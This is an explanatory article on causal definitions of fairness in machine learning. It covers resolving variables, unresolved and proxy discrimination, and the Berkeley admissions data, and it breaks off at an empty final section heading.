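# Resolved and unresolved discrimination in causal graphs, and what is lost when a path is removed

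## Causal graphs and the two kinds of influence

Resolved influence and unresolved discrimination are terms from the study of fairness in machine learning, where researchers try to define when a program that learns from data discriminates. The program is a *predictor*, written R, which is a rule that takes in facts about a person and outputs a score or a decision. A *protected attribute*, written A, is a characteristic such as sex or race on which decisions should not wrongly depend. The word "wrongly" is needed because A usually affects a decision along several routes, and most people object to only some of them. For example, a fire service discriminates if it turns women away for being women. If it instead requires every applicant to carry a heavy load up a ladder, it will also hire fewer women, but many people who condemn the first practice would accept the second.

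*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) formalizes this difference. An analyst draws the paths from A to R as a graph, marks the variables through which influence may legitimately flow, and checks whether any path bypasses them. Influence along such a path is unresolved discrimination. The paper also shows that, in a simple linear model, a predictor without access to A may be unable to remove the unresolved influence without also removing legitimate influence.

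### The Berkeley admissions of 1973

The standard example, which is much older than the theory, is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which received 12,763 applications in the autumn of 1973. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) gives the admission rates as about 44.2% for the 8,442 men and 34.6% for the 4,321 women. With that many applicants, chance does not plausibly explain a gap of almost ten percentage points.

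Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell investigated in a 1975 article in *Science*. Berkeley's 101 departments chose their own students, so the three looked at departments one at a time, and the pattern mostly went away. Of the 85 departments they compared, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected and six admitted significantly fewer men. The six largest departments show what was going on. These figures come from a textbook extract on the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* page:

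| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments, but their overall rate was fifteen percentage points lower because of where they applied. More than half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while only 133 of the 1,835 women did. According to a companion page from the University of Pennsylvania, if both sexes had applied to the departments in the same proportions, the rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

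Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell concluded that the admissions committees had shown no pattern of discrimination. In their view, women's upbringing and schooling had put them at a disadvantage before they applied to Berkeley, by steering them towards crowded fields.

### Graphs and structural equations

That conclusion is a claim about causes, and a *causal graph* makes it explicit. Each node of the graph is a variable. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second, and the arrows never form a loop. For Berkeley, let A be the applicant's sex, E the department and R the admission decision. Sex influences the choice of department (A → E), departments differ in how many people they admit (E → R), and there may or may not be a further arrow straight from sex to the decision (A → R). A *directed path* is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, so this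 graph has two of them from A to R: the single arrow A → R, and the chain A → E → R. Department choice sits in the middle of the chain, which makes it a *mediator*. (Kilbertus and colleagues label it X when they draw this example, but E is the letter they later give to variables that play its role.)

Behind the arrows stand *structural equations*, one for each variable. Each equation sets a variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term N that covers everything the graph leaves out:

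A = N_A

E = f_E(A, N_E)

R = f_R(A, E, N_R)

The equals sign assigns the value on the right to the variable on the left, as in a computer program, so you cannot turn the equation around. The noise terms are independent of one another. You can compute all the variables in order, starting from those with no causes in the graph, so a full set of equations fixes the joint distribution of the data. But quite different sets of equations can produce the same distribution, so you cannot in general tell from data alone whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination.

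When R is a program and not a committee, the designer writes its equation. The other equations describe how the world produces sex ratios, department choices and exam results, and the designer has to take them as they are. R is a function of the inputs the designer gives it, so Kilbertus and colleagues draw the predictor as a node with arrows coming in from those inputs. No arrows go out, because a prediction does not change the applicant's department or sex. It may well change who applies next year, but the graph covers only one round of decisions.

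### Holding the department fixed

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this framework, reads the Berkeley dispute as a question about the *direct effect* of sex on admission, the part that does not pass through department choice. He finds the same question in employment law, and in his 2001 paper *Direct and Indirect Effects*, cited here as Pearl (2013), he quotes a 1996 appeals court opinion. According to the opinion, the question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same." The parties are not litigating how sex affects qualifications or how qualifications affect hiring.

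To isolate a direct effect, you have to hold the mediator fixed. There are two ways to do this, which are easy to confuse. *Conditioning* on a variable means selecting the cases in which it happened to take a certain value, for example by looking only at people who applied to department C. *Intervening* on it means setting its value from outside, for example by sending every applicant to department C regardless of their preference. An intervention that sets E to e is written do(E = e). It deletes the arrows into E on the graph and replaces the equation for E with E = e, leaving the other equations unchanged.

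The table above conditions on department. The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel at the time that department and decision may share a hidden cause, such as the applicant's state of residence. Such a cause can hide discrimination, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a department admits 60% of Californian men and 20% of other men, but 50% of Californian women and 10% of other women. Half of the university's applicants of each sex are Californian. Men choose this department at the same rate wherever they come from, so half of its male applicants are Californian and it admits 40% of its male applicants overall. Women from out of state tend to avoid it, so three quarters of its female applicants are Californian, and it admits 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40% of them too. Conditioning on the department therefore shows no difference between the sexes, but if we intervened by sending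 every applicant there, it would admit 30% of women and 40% of men.

Whether a breakdown by department answers the question depends on what else is in the graph. On a lecture slide at UCLA, Pearl asks why anyone should break down the Berkeley figures by department rather than by some other variable. He pairs this puzzle with an old dispute about pay discrimination. Some analysts compared the salaries of equally qualified men and women, others compared the qualifications of equally paid men and women, and the two methods gave opposite conclusions.

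Bhadane and colleagues observe that fairness papers using the Berkeley example generally assume that no hidden cause affects both department and decision. When they allowed for such a cause and reanalysed the six-department data, they found that the data were compatible with a graph that has no arrow A → R, but did not rule the arrow out. They conclude that fairness in this case is "undecidable" from the available data. That seems right, and it means the 1975 conclusion is weaker than its reputation suggests.

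Suppose, though, that no hidden cause exists. Intervening and conditioning on the department then give the same answer, and one more choice remains, namely which department to hold fixed. Pearl distinguishes the *controlled* direct effect, where everyone goes to one department of the analyst's choosing, from the *natural* direct effect, where each applicant keeps the department they would have chosen anyway and only their sex changes in the eyes of the committee. The average natural effect of changing A from a to a′ is then

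Σ_e [P(R = 1 | A = a′, E = e) − P(R = 1 | A = a, E = e)] · P(E = e | A = a)

The natural direct effect averages the gap in admission rates within each department, weighted by how many people of the starting sex applied there. In the six-department figures, treating the men's applications as women's raises their admission rate from about 45% to about 52%, while treating the women's applications as men's leaves their rate at 30%. The results differ because department A, which favoured women by twenty points, drew hundreds of male applicants but few women. The effect for women is close to zero because their advantage in A, B, D and F almost exactly cancels their disadvantage in C and E. Bhadane and colleagues warn that a natural direct effect can vanish even when individual departments favour opposite sexes.

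### Resolving variables and unresolved discrimination

The 2017 criterion avoids the averaging because it depends only on whether a forbidden path exists, not on how much influence travels along it. It also covers more than the direct effect, because an analyst may object to some indirect paths too.

Kilbertus and colleagues define a *resolving variable* as any node of the graph that A influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". The label records a judgement. Nothing in the data or in the arrows makes a variable resolving, and whether department choice deserves the label is open to argument. The second definition builds on the first. A variable V exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if two conditions hold:

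1. V is not itself a resolving variable.
2. There is a directed path from A to V that no resolving variable blocks.

A resolving variable blocks a path when it lies on the path strictly between the two ends. V fails if even one path is unblocked. V can be the predictor or one of the features, so the analyst can inspect the inputs before a predictor exists.

To see the definition at work, add one more feature to the Berkeley graph. Let X be a mark that a reader gives to the applicant's personal statement. Sex may affect X directly, if men and women learn to write about themselves differently and readers prefer one manner. It may also affect X through the department, if statements addressed to physicists earn different marks from statements addressed to historians. Count department choice E as resolving and X as not. Four directed paths now lead from A to R:

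| Path | How sex gets through | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A → R | The decision rule uses sex itself | Unresolved: nothing lies between A and R |
| A → E → R | Some departments admit fewer people | Resolved: E blocks the path |
| A → X → R | Readers prefer a manner of writing more common in one sex | Unresolved: X lies on the path but is not resolving |
| A → E → X → R | Departments attract statements that earn different marks | Resolved: E blocks the path before X |

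The last path, which causes problems later, reaches R through X, a non-resolving variable. It still counts as resolved because the definition requires only that a resolving variable appear somewhere along the path. The order doesn't matter, so a path A → X → E → R would also be resolved. Two of the four paths therefore enter the predictor through the same input, but only one of them is acceptable.

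The linear model in the 2017 paper puts numbers to this. Its structural equations for the two features are

E = α_E A + N_E

X = α_X A + βE + N_X

where α_E, α_X and β measure the strength of the arrows A → E, A → X and E → X. Substitute the first equation into the second:

X = (α_X + βα_E) A + βN_E + N_X

The term α_X is the unresolved influence of sex on the mark, and βα_E is the resolved influence through the department. With α_X = 1, α_E = 2 and β = 1.5, a one-unit change in A moves X by 4 units, of which 3 are resolved. A predictor that uses X as an input receives all 4 units. X exhibits unresolved discrimination under the definition, and would even if 99% of the influence were resolved.

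### Where the burden of proof lies

Kilbertus and colleagues call the outlook behind this definition the *skeptic viewpoint*. Every path from A to R is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable. If an analyst forgets to label a variable, or can't decide how to label it, it counts as non-resolving.

Their paper also describes the *benevolent viewpoint*, which reverses the default by permitting every path from A to R except those that pass through a *proxy*. A proxy is a variable that A affects, that can stand in for A, and that the analyst thinks should not affect the prediction. For example, a reader can infer an applicant's sex fairly reliably from their first name, but can't infer their ability to do physics. The formal definition mirrors the earlier one. A variable exhibits *potential proxy discrimination* if it is not itself a proxy and some directed path from A to it passes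 through one. The discrimination is called "potential" because a predictor with access to the proxy may be able to cancel its influence, for instance by weighting the name directly to offset what it contributes through other features.

In the personal statement example, as long as nobody has labelled X, the sceptic objects to the path A → X → R and the benevolent analyst allows it. The sceptical rule catches discrimination that no one anticipated, but it rules out a great deal when A influences many variables, as sex and race tend to. The benevolent rule leaves far more information available to the predictor but catches only what someone thought to list.

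Read literally, the benevolent rule permits even the arrow A → R, since no proxy lies on it. This is less absurd than it sounds, because a program reads sex only through something like a ticked box, a name or a photograph, which an analyst can label as a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues separate the protected attribute from the proxies that reveal it, partly because nobody can run an experiment that changes a person's race or sex, and it is hard even to say what such a change would involve. Someone could alter a proxy P, so the intervention do(P = p) has a fairly clear meaning, such as putting a different name at the top of the form. A predictor is free of proxy discrimination if the distribution of R under this intervention is the same for every value p.

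### Two statistical criteria as special cases

Before 2017, most formal work on fairness used criteria that depend only on the joint distribution of the data, not on a causal graph. Two of these criteria correspond to particular choices of resolving variables.

*Demographic parity* requires R and A to be statistically independent, so that every group receives each prediction at the same rate. The Berkeley decisions violate it, because 44% of men and 35% of women were admitted. If an analyst accepts no variable as resolving, no path can be blocked, so every directed path from A to R counts as unresolved discrimination. Forbidding all such paths is a causal analogue of demographic parity, since both express the idea that the protected attribute should not affect the prediction.

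Either can still hold without the other. Let A be religion, and suppose that the region where a family lives influences both its religion and the quality of the local schools. A predictor that uses exam results may then score one religion lower on average, which violates demographic parity, although no directed path runs from religion to R. Now let α_X equal −βα_E in the linear model above. The two influences on X cancel, so a predictor that uses only X satisfies demographic parity even though two directed paths run from A to the predictor.

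*Equalized odds* requires R and A to be independent among people with the same actual outcome Y. For example, a predictor of loan default must flag the same share of eventual defaulters in every group, and the same share of people who repay in every group. The causal analogue treats only Y as resolving, so the protected attribute may influence the prediction only through the true outcome. Because Y is unknown when the predictor runs, this influence must also pass through something Y affects. If a disease is more common in men, and a blood test detects the disease, then sex influences the test-based prediction along A → Y → X → R, which the criterion allows. If the test also reads higher in healthy men than in healthy women, there is a second path, A → X → R, which it forbids. Here too the graph criterion does not require strict statistical independence. Neither version of this second test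 can be applied to the Berkeley records, because they contain no Y; they don't show which of the rejected applicants would have finished the degree.

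## Deciding which variables count as resolving

Two analysts can agree on every arrow in the Berkeley graph and how strong each one is, and still disagree about whether department choice is a resolving variable. Their disagreement is moral, or legal where a statute covers the case.

Whoever builds the predictor has a reason to label more variables as resolving. In *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, Plečko and Meinshausen (2019) simulated five features with the same small difference between two groups, then labelled them resolving one at a time. As they labelled more features, the predictions became more accurate and the gap between the groups widened.

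### Grounds for the label

The most familiar reason to count a variable as resolving is that people choose it freely. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest leaving the effect of department choice alone if you believe everybody is free to choose a department. But some people are freer to choose than others. Although any applicant in 1973 could apply to any department, a woman whose school had steered her away from advanced mathematics could not usefully apply to physics. A free choice is also not always enough. Men choose to play rugby more often than women do, and a bank that gave applicants points for rugby would still need to justify doing so.

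Rugby has no connection to the work at the bank. Relevance to the task is a second ground for calling a variable resolving, and Plečko and Meinshausen illustrate it with physical strength. An employer hiring for a physical job might treat strength as resolving, while an athletics training programme might not want to give men an advantage for it. Sex influences strength in the same way in both cases, but the employer needs people who can already move boxes, whereas the programme exists to make people stronger. So although Kilbertus and colleagues word their definition as a judgement about how A influences a variable, you can't make that judgement without knowing what the predictor is for. You also need to know how much of the variable the task requires. If the heaviest box weighs 20 kg, a test with 40 kg boxes excludes women who could do the job, and a graph with a node marked "strength" doesn't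 show this.

US employment law contains a version of the same idea. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, summarize the doctrine of *disparate impact*, under which a practice that looks neutral can be discriminatory because of its effect on a protected group. The practice may still be lawful if it is relevant enough to the business, which lawyers call *business necessity* or job-relatedness. In the leading case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required new employees outside its lowest-paid department to have a high-school diploma and pass two general aptitude tests. These requirements excluded black applicants far more often than white ones, and the company had not shown that they had much to do with the jobs. Employees who had neither finished school nor taken the tests were already doing the work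 satisfactorily.

Congress wrote the business necessity test into statute in 1991, along with a rule that an employer can lose a case over a job-related practice if it refuses to adopt an alternative with a less unequal effect. A yes-or-no label for whether a variable is resolving cannot represent that rule. A diploma might count as resolving until someone devises a skills test that predicts performance equally well and excludes fewer people.

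In educational testing, the variable usually treated as resolving is the ability that the test is meant to measure. Test designers look for *differential item functioning*, which occurs when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, draws this as a graph with two routes from group to answer. The direct arrow is unfair, but the route through ability is permissible because ability is a "resolving mediator". Suppose boys do better on a mathematics question about baseball averages. The direct arrow represents any advantage they get from knowing the rules of baseball, and the route through ability represents any advantage they get from having studied more mathematics.

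Suk adds that the permissible routes must be justified by both what the test measures and how people will use the scores. Reading speed might be part of the relevant ability in a test for proofreaders, but a nuisance in a test of physics. In practice, nobody observes ability directly. If designers estimate it from the other questions on the test, and most of those are about baseball too, the estimate will also be biased.

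Free choice is a claim about the arrow A → E, while relevance, business necessity and tested ability are claims about what happens after E. An employer can therefore have an excellent argument that a diploma matters for the work without having any argument that black and white children had an equal chance of getting one.

### When injustice shaped the variable

The Court in *Griggs* did notice this. The opinion mentions that the black workers who sued Duke Power, whose plant was in North Carolina, had received an inferior education in segregated schools. But the Court ruled for them because the company's requirements were not connected to the jobs. If the work had really needed a diploma, the workers would probably have lost despite the history of the schools.

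Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, raise the same problem about college admissions. They regard the direct arrow from sex to admission as certainly unfair, but think the path through department choice could be fair or unfair, depending on whose responsibility is in question. Rejecting more women because of where they applied could be fair as far as the college's responsibility goes, but unfair as a matter of society's responsibility if women applied to some departments less often because of "overt or covert societal discouragement". Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell came to much the same view of Berkeley when they cleared the committees and blamed upbringing and schooling. This division of responsibility is workable, but it also lets institutions pass on the blame, from the university to the schools and from the schools to the parents.

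Economists and philosophers have had a similar argument about effort. Theories of equality of opportunity hold that people's success should depend on their own efforts and not on circumstances outside their control, such as family background. Dardanoni, Fields and colleagues observe in *How Demanding Should Equality of Opportunity Be* that this view is widely shared, but that people disagree about what counts as effort and what counts as circumstances. The two are hard to separate partly because circumstances affect effort.

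Jusot, Tubeuf and Trannoy (2010), in *Effort or Circumstances*, quote an exchange on this point from a 1998 book by the economist John Roemer. Roemer's example is Asian children, who in his account generally work hard at school because their parents press them to. The children don't control the pressure, so he would not reward the extra effort it produces. He wants to proceed as if "we could somehow disembody individuals from their circumstances". According to Roemer, the political philosopher Brian Barry replied that family pressure does not make the children's high effort "less admirable and less deserving".

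The linear model makes the disagreement exact. Let A be 1 for children whose parents press them and 0 for other children, and suppose that weekly hours of study are

E = 5 + 4A + N_E

Suppose Ann's parents press her to study, and she studies for 10 hours, one more than is typical for children in her situation. Ben's parents don't press him, and he studies for 7 hours, two more than is typical in his. Barry would reward total effort, E, and rank Ann ahead, which treats effort as a resolving variable. Roemer would reward only N_E, the part of effort that A does not explain, and rank Ben ahead, which treats effort as non-resolving.

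Roemer (2009) turns his position into a general method in *How to Equalize Opportunities*. He groups people with similar circumstances into types, and recommends policies that equalize results across types but leave inequality within each type, because he thinks people who make more effort should do better. He argues that nobody has to solve the problem of free will first, but somebody still has to choose the circumstances. Roemer (2024), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, gives this task to the researcher, who therefore has to make the moral judgement.

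Jusot and colleagues add a third position, taken from the philosopher Adam Swift. On this view, even some of the parents' influence is legitimate, because parents pass on habits and values through family life, which we have reason to protect. Jusot and colleagues used a French health survey from 2006 to measure how much the choice between the three positions matters. The share of inequality in self-assessed health due to circumstances such as family background differed by only a few percentage points between the positions. Circumstances explained up to 46% of the inequality, and effort, in the form of a healthy lifestyle, explained at most 8%.

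That result is unlikely to carry over to Berkeley. Effort explained so little of the inequality in health that its classification hardly mattered. In the six-department figures, if there is no hidden cause, the whole gap between men and women runs through department choice, so whether there is anything to correct depends on whether that choice counts as resolving.

A theory like Roemer's is also of limited use to an employer, because it concerns what a whole society owes its members. Roemer's 1998 book separates the ideal of levelling the playing field from a narrower principle of nondiscrimination, under which candidates for a position should be judged only on attributes relevant to it. This distinction fits the two uses of strength quite well. Training beginners in athletics is part of levelling the field, and hiring warehouse workers comes afterwards. Graduate admission is a harder case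 because a department selects the people who seem likely to do the best work and is also one of the places where they learn how to do it.

Injustice can also shape the outcome Y. The causal version of equalized odds treats Y as resolving, which assumes that it hasn't. Chiappa and Isaac's counterexample is COMPAS, a tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, the recorded rate of reoffending was 52% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. These records depend on arrests or convictions, and police patrol some neighbourhoods, often poor and non-white ones, much more than others. A predictor that matched the records perfectly would satisfy equalized odds but still reproduce the effect of the uneven patrols.

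### Labels for variables, arrows and paths

An analyst who labels a variable as resolving approves everything that reaches the predictor through it, even if only one of the arrows into and out of it is acceptable. Chiappa and Isaac give an example in which the arrow out of the variable is unfair. Suppose the college lowers admission rates in the departments that women tend to choose. Even if every applicant chose freely, the arrow out of department choice, E → R, is unfair. This doesn't count as unresolved discrimination if department choice is labeled as resolving, because the path passes through it.

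A variable can also be hard to classify because of the paths leading into it. In the 2020 journal version of their paper, Plečko and Meinshausen consider a predictor of reoffending that uses prior convictions (E). Race (A) affects convictions both directly, A → E, and through the amount of policing a person experiences (X), A → X → E. They want to remove the influence through policing, because heavier policing leads to more convictions, but they think the direct influence might be permissible. Treating E as resolving allows both paths and treating it as non-resolving allows neither, so they write that "in some sense, both choices would be wrong."

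Their solution is to label arrows. For each variable, the analyst lists the direct causes that carry unwanted influence from A. The list is empty for a resolving variable and includes every direct cause for a non-resolving one. For prior convictions, it contains only policing. Sometimes you can get the same result with ordinary labels by drawing a finer graph. Suppose A → E stands for A → W → E, where W is an acceptable intermediate cause. If you label W resolving and leave E and X unlabelled, A → W → E → R is resolved and A → X → E → R is not.

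The most general approach is to judge every path separately. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that this would be more comprehensive, but call it "tedious in practice". For example, if ten features lie between A and R, and every variable has an arrow to every later one, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 directed paths from A to R to judge instead of ten variables.

As a compromise, Plečko and Bareinboim sort the influences into a few bundles. In their main example, these are the direct effect, the indirect effect, and the spurious association that arises when something else is related to both A and R. The analyst gives each bundle a 1 if business necessity covers it and a 0 if not. Assigning all zeros leads to demographic parity, while assigning all ones leads to *predictive parity*, which requires Y and A to be independent among people who receive the same prediction. Most real cases fall between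 these extremes. Using a few bundles keeps the task manageable, but the indirect bundle recombines the policing route and the acceptable route unless the analyst splits it.

Labelling a variable as resolving can also, in effect, cover variables downstream of it. In another of Plečko and Meinshausen's simulations, one feature was the only cause of a second, apart from noise, and labelling just the first as resolving gave almost the same results as labelling both. Similarly, an analyst who accepts department choice as resolving also accepts anything that sex affects only through the department, such as which professors are available to write a reference.

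### Proxies and variables that are merely non-resolving

The machine-learning conference NIPS accepted the paper by Kilbertus and colleagues in 2017 and published the reviews. One reviewer asked exactly how a proxy differs from a non-resolving variable, and whether the difference lies only in how people use them.

Proxies and non-resolving variables differ little on the graph, because A affects both. They differ in how much information the predictor has to give up. To avoid proxy discrimination, a predictor must not respond to the proxy P, so it loses P's noise term along with the influence of A. For a non-resolving variable X, only the influence of A is objectionable, and the predictor may keep X's noise term, N_X, if it can separate it from that influence.

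The noise in a first name is whatever made someone's parents prefer Anna to Maria, which is useless to an admissions committee. But the noise in the mark for a personal statement includes how well the applicant writes, so if you label the mark a proxy, you discard information about writing ability along with the bias.

The same reviewer doubted that proxies are the right thing to control. The reviewer noted that organizations often know people's self-declared sex or race, and that sex affects employment not only through names but also through the opportunities people get and the attitudes they meet. This criticism is fair if an analyst considers only names, but it matters less if the analyst also lists the variables through which those other influences act.

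### A resolving variable with no effect on the outcome

Nothing in the definition requires a resolving variable to have any effect on Y. Plečko and Meinshausen use a small linear model to show how this can go wrong. Here is a version with round numbers, in which half of the people have A = 1, the other half have A = 0, and every noise term has a variance of 1:

X = ½A + N_X

E = 2A + N_E

Y = ½X + N_Y

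The group with A = 1 averages ½ higher on X, so its average outcome is ¼ higher. E has no effect on Y. Suppose an analyst labels E, but not X, as resolving and removes A's influence from X by computing X̃ = X − ½A, which leaves only N_X. The analyst then fits a linear predictor of Y using X̃ and E.

You might expect E to get a weight of zero. But the analyst has adjusted the feature and not the outcome, which still contains the influence of A:

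Y = ½X̃ + ¼A + N_Y

The predictor cannot use A directly, and E is the best available indicator of it. The covariance of E and Y is ⅛ and the variance of E is 2, so least squares gives E a weight of 1/16. E differs by 2 between the groups, so the average prediction differs by ⅛, which is half of the original gap. A has no influence on X̃, and its only path to R goes through a resolving variable, so the predictor passes the test for unresolved discrimination. Yet E is irrelevant to the outcome, and the predictor is using it as a proxy for A.

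Plečko and Meinshausen therefore add a requirement, which they call the *resolver-induced parity gap*. With A = 1 as the higher-scoring group, it is

average of [R(A = 1) − R(A = 0)] ≤ average of [Y(A = 1) − Y(A = 1, E = E(A = 0))]

The left side is the gap in predictions. The right side is how much the average outcome would fall if we set A to 1 for everyone but gave them the values of E they would have had with A = 0. In the example, E has no effect on Y, so the right side is zero and a gap of ⅛ is too large.

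The analyst can meet the requirement in two ways. One is to remove A's influence from the training outcomes as well as from X, which takes the ¼A out of Y. The other is to train on the original data, where E explains nothing beyond what X explains, and then apply the resulting predictor to the adjusted features. Both give E a weight of zero.

The 2019 paper presents the added requirement as necessary whenever there are resolving variables. The journal version moves it to an appendix, calls it "good practice", and allows that some readers may not think it strictly necessary. The earlier wording seems better, because relevance, business necessity and tested ability all depend on E mattering for the task. The example of the bank that likes rugby players also suggests that free choice is not enough if E doesn't matter for the task. But the requirement is only as reliable as the outcome data.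 If Y is a rating by managers who favour rugby players, then playing rugby does affect Y, and a gap due to playing rugby would meet the requirement.

### Whether sex is separate from its effects

All of this assumes that sex and department choice are separate variables and that one affects the other. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann dispute this assumption in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). A causal graph requires *modularity*, meaning that you can intervene on one mechanism without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what makes it the social category it is. Similarly, the rule in chess that checkmating the king ends the game is part of what makes the piece a king, rather than an effect of its being one.

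The objection applies to Berkeley if being a woman in 1973 partly meant being someone whom families and schools steered away from engineering. You then cannot change an applicant's sex and hold the steering fixed, or the reverse. The variable A in the arrow A → E is therefore not well defined, so there is no good answer to whether A influences E acceptably. On this view, the analyst should describe what the social category consists of and then argue directly about how an institution ought to treat the people in it.

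One reply is to intervene on something narrower than sex or race, as Kilbertus and colleagues do with their proxies. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger has since pointed out that most experiments on racial discrimination manipulate only a signal of race, such as the name on a CV, and has defended them as evidence of discrimination. Manipulating a signal works well for the direct arrow A → R but does little for A → E, because a different name on an application doesn't change which department the applicant chose.

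Several years before the objection, the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested a reply that does apply to A → E. Their *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016) treats race as a collection of components, some of which can change, such as neighbourhood or dialect. For Berkeley, we could similarly replace the arrow from sex with one from, say, the advice that school counsellors gave to girls. You can imagine different advice without imagining a different sex. The label is also easier to debate, because "is it acceptable for counsellors to steer girls away from physics?" is a clearer question than "is it acceptable for sex to affect department choice?"

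Another option is to intervene only on E. Writing about race and health in 2014, Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson asked how much of a disparity would remain if the groups had the same distribution of a mediator such as income. The Berkeley calculation that equalized where men and women applied is of this kind, and it doesn't change anyone's sex.

Given these replies, most of the calculations still hold, but an analyst cannot draw the graph first, as a neutral description, and bring in values only when labelling it. Choosing which components of sex to draw as separate nodes already affects what the analyst can excuse by labelling a variable as resolving.

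### Questions to answer in writing

Since generous labels tend to make a predictor look more accurate, you should answer these questions before anyone trains it:

1. What does the dataset actually record under A? It could be a legal category, a ticked box, or someone's guess from a name.
2. By what routes does A affect E, and would you accept each of them on its own? If not, label the arrows separately.
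3. What is the decision for? Would you keep the label if the same variable decided who gets training and not who gets a job?
4. What evidence do you have that E affects the outcome, how large is the effect, and who produced the outcome records?
5. Has the organization making the decision changed E, or changed how much E counts, in a way that affects one group more?
6. If earlier injustice shaped E, who should correct for it, and why should it not be this organization?
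7. Could another measure do the same job with a smaller difference between groups?
8. Which other variables does A affect only through E? You are accepting A's influence on those too.
9. What would you have to learn to withdraw the label?

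## Testing a predictor for unresolved discrimination

In general, you can't test a predictor for unresolved discrimination by running statistics on its outputs. Kilbertus and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 of their 2017 paper that no *observational criterion* can generally determine whether the best possible predictor, or the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds, exhibits unresolved discrimination. Observational criteria, such as demographic parity and equalized odds, use only the joint distribution of the data. The result holds even if you know this distribution exactly and have already labelled the resolving variables.

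### Two graphs, one dataset

The proof reuses two examples from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). Suppose a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan. A is 1 or −1 depending on the applicant's group, Y is 1 if the applicant repays and −1 if not, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

In the *income graph* (on the left in the 2017 paper), group affects income, X₁, and income alone determines the chance of repaying:

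A = 1 or −1, with probability ½ each

X₁ = a normal draw with variance 1, whose mean is A + 1 with probability σ(2A) and A − 1 otherwise

Y = 1 with probability σ(2X₁), otherwise −1

X₂ = X₁ − A

In the *record graph* (on the right), group affects repayment in some way that doesn't involve income. Repayment habits then show up in a record of the applicant's financial activity, X₂, and X₁ is just a number that adds the group to the record:

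A = 1 or −1, with probability ½ each

Y = 1 with probability σ(2A), otherwise −1

X₂ = Y + N₂, where N₂ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1

X₁ = A + X₂

These equations produce exactly the same data. X₂ equals X₁ − A in both, so you only need to compare A, X₁ and Y:

1. A is a fair coin toss in both graphs.
2. In the record graph, X₁ = A + Y + N₂. Since Y is 1 with probability σ(2A), the mean of X₁ is A + 1 with that probability and A − 1 otherwise. That is the equation for X₁ in the income graph.
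3. In the income graph, the probability that Y = 1 is σ(2X₁), whatever the group. In the record graph, the odds of repaying are e^(2A) before you look at the record, and seeing the record multiplies them by e^(2X₂). The product is e^(2(A + X₂)) = e^(2X₁), which again gives a probability of σ(2X₁).

For example, one applicant might have A = 1 and X₂ = −0.5, and another A = −1 and X₂ = 1.5. Both then have X₁ = 0.5 and a 73% chance of repaying. In the income graph, their chances are equal because they earn the same. In the record graph, the first applicant has a worse record, but this is offset by belonging to a group that repays more often.

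The best predictor is therefore R = X₁ in both cases. Suppose X₁ is resolving. In the income graph, R depends on A only through income, so all of A's influence on R is resolved. In the record graph, X₁ adds no information about Y beyond A and X₂, so Kilbertus and colleagues draw R with arrows from A and X₂. The paths A → R and A → Y → X₂ → R both bypass X₁, so R exhibits unresolved discrimination.

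This verdict may depend on how one draws R. A program that literally reads the column X₁ would pass in the record graph too, because every path to it would go through X₁. The equalized-odds half of the theorem gives a cleaner example, because the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds is R = X₂ in both graphs, so the program reads the same column in each. Suppose Y is the only resolving variable, as in the causal analogue of equalized odds. In the record graph, the only path is A → Y → X₂ → R, which is resolved. In the income graph, A → X₂ → R bypasses Y and is unresolved. There the bank subtracts A from each applicant's income, so an applicant with A = 1 needs an income two units higher to get the same score as an applicant with A = −1. Hardt, Price and Srebro call this "corrective discrimination".

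A real bank would know whether a column contained incomes, but an observational criterion doesn't use that knowledge about how the numbers were produced.

### Faithfulness

The example relies on an exact cancellation. In the record graph, A and X₂ are independent among people with the same Y, because A reaches X₂ only through Y. The data are the same in the income graph, so this independence must hold there too, even though that graph has an arrow from A to X₂. The influence along this arrow happens to offset the influence through income.

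A distribution is *faithful* to a graph if every independence in the data follows from the shape of the graph rather than from the particular numbers in the equations. If you assume faithfulness, the independences in the data narrow the possible graphs to a *Markov equivalence class*, a set of graphs that all imply the same independences. The income graph and the record graph belong to different classes, so the same data could not be faithful to both, which is why the proof has to violate the assumption.

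Exact cancellations seem unlikely, and many methods for learning graphs from data assume that they don't occur, an assumption called faithfulness. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that people who design predictors often cancel influences on purpose. X₂ in the income graph is what a bank would compute to make income satisfy equalized odds. A method that assumes faithfulness would then find that A and R are independent given Y, and infer that no arrow runs from A to R, even though a designer has tuned one to cancel another influence. The assumption is therefore least safe for predictors that someone has already tried to make fair.

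### Checking the paths

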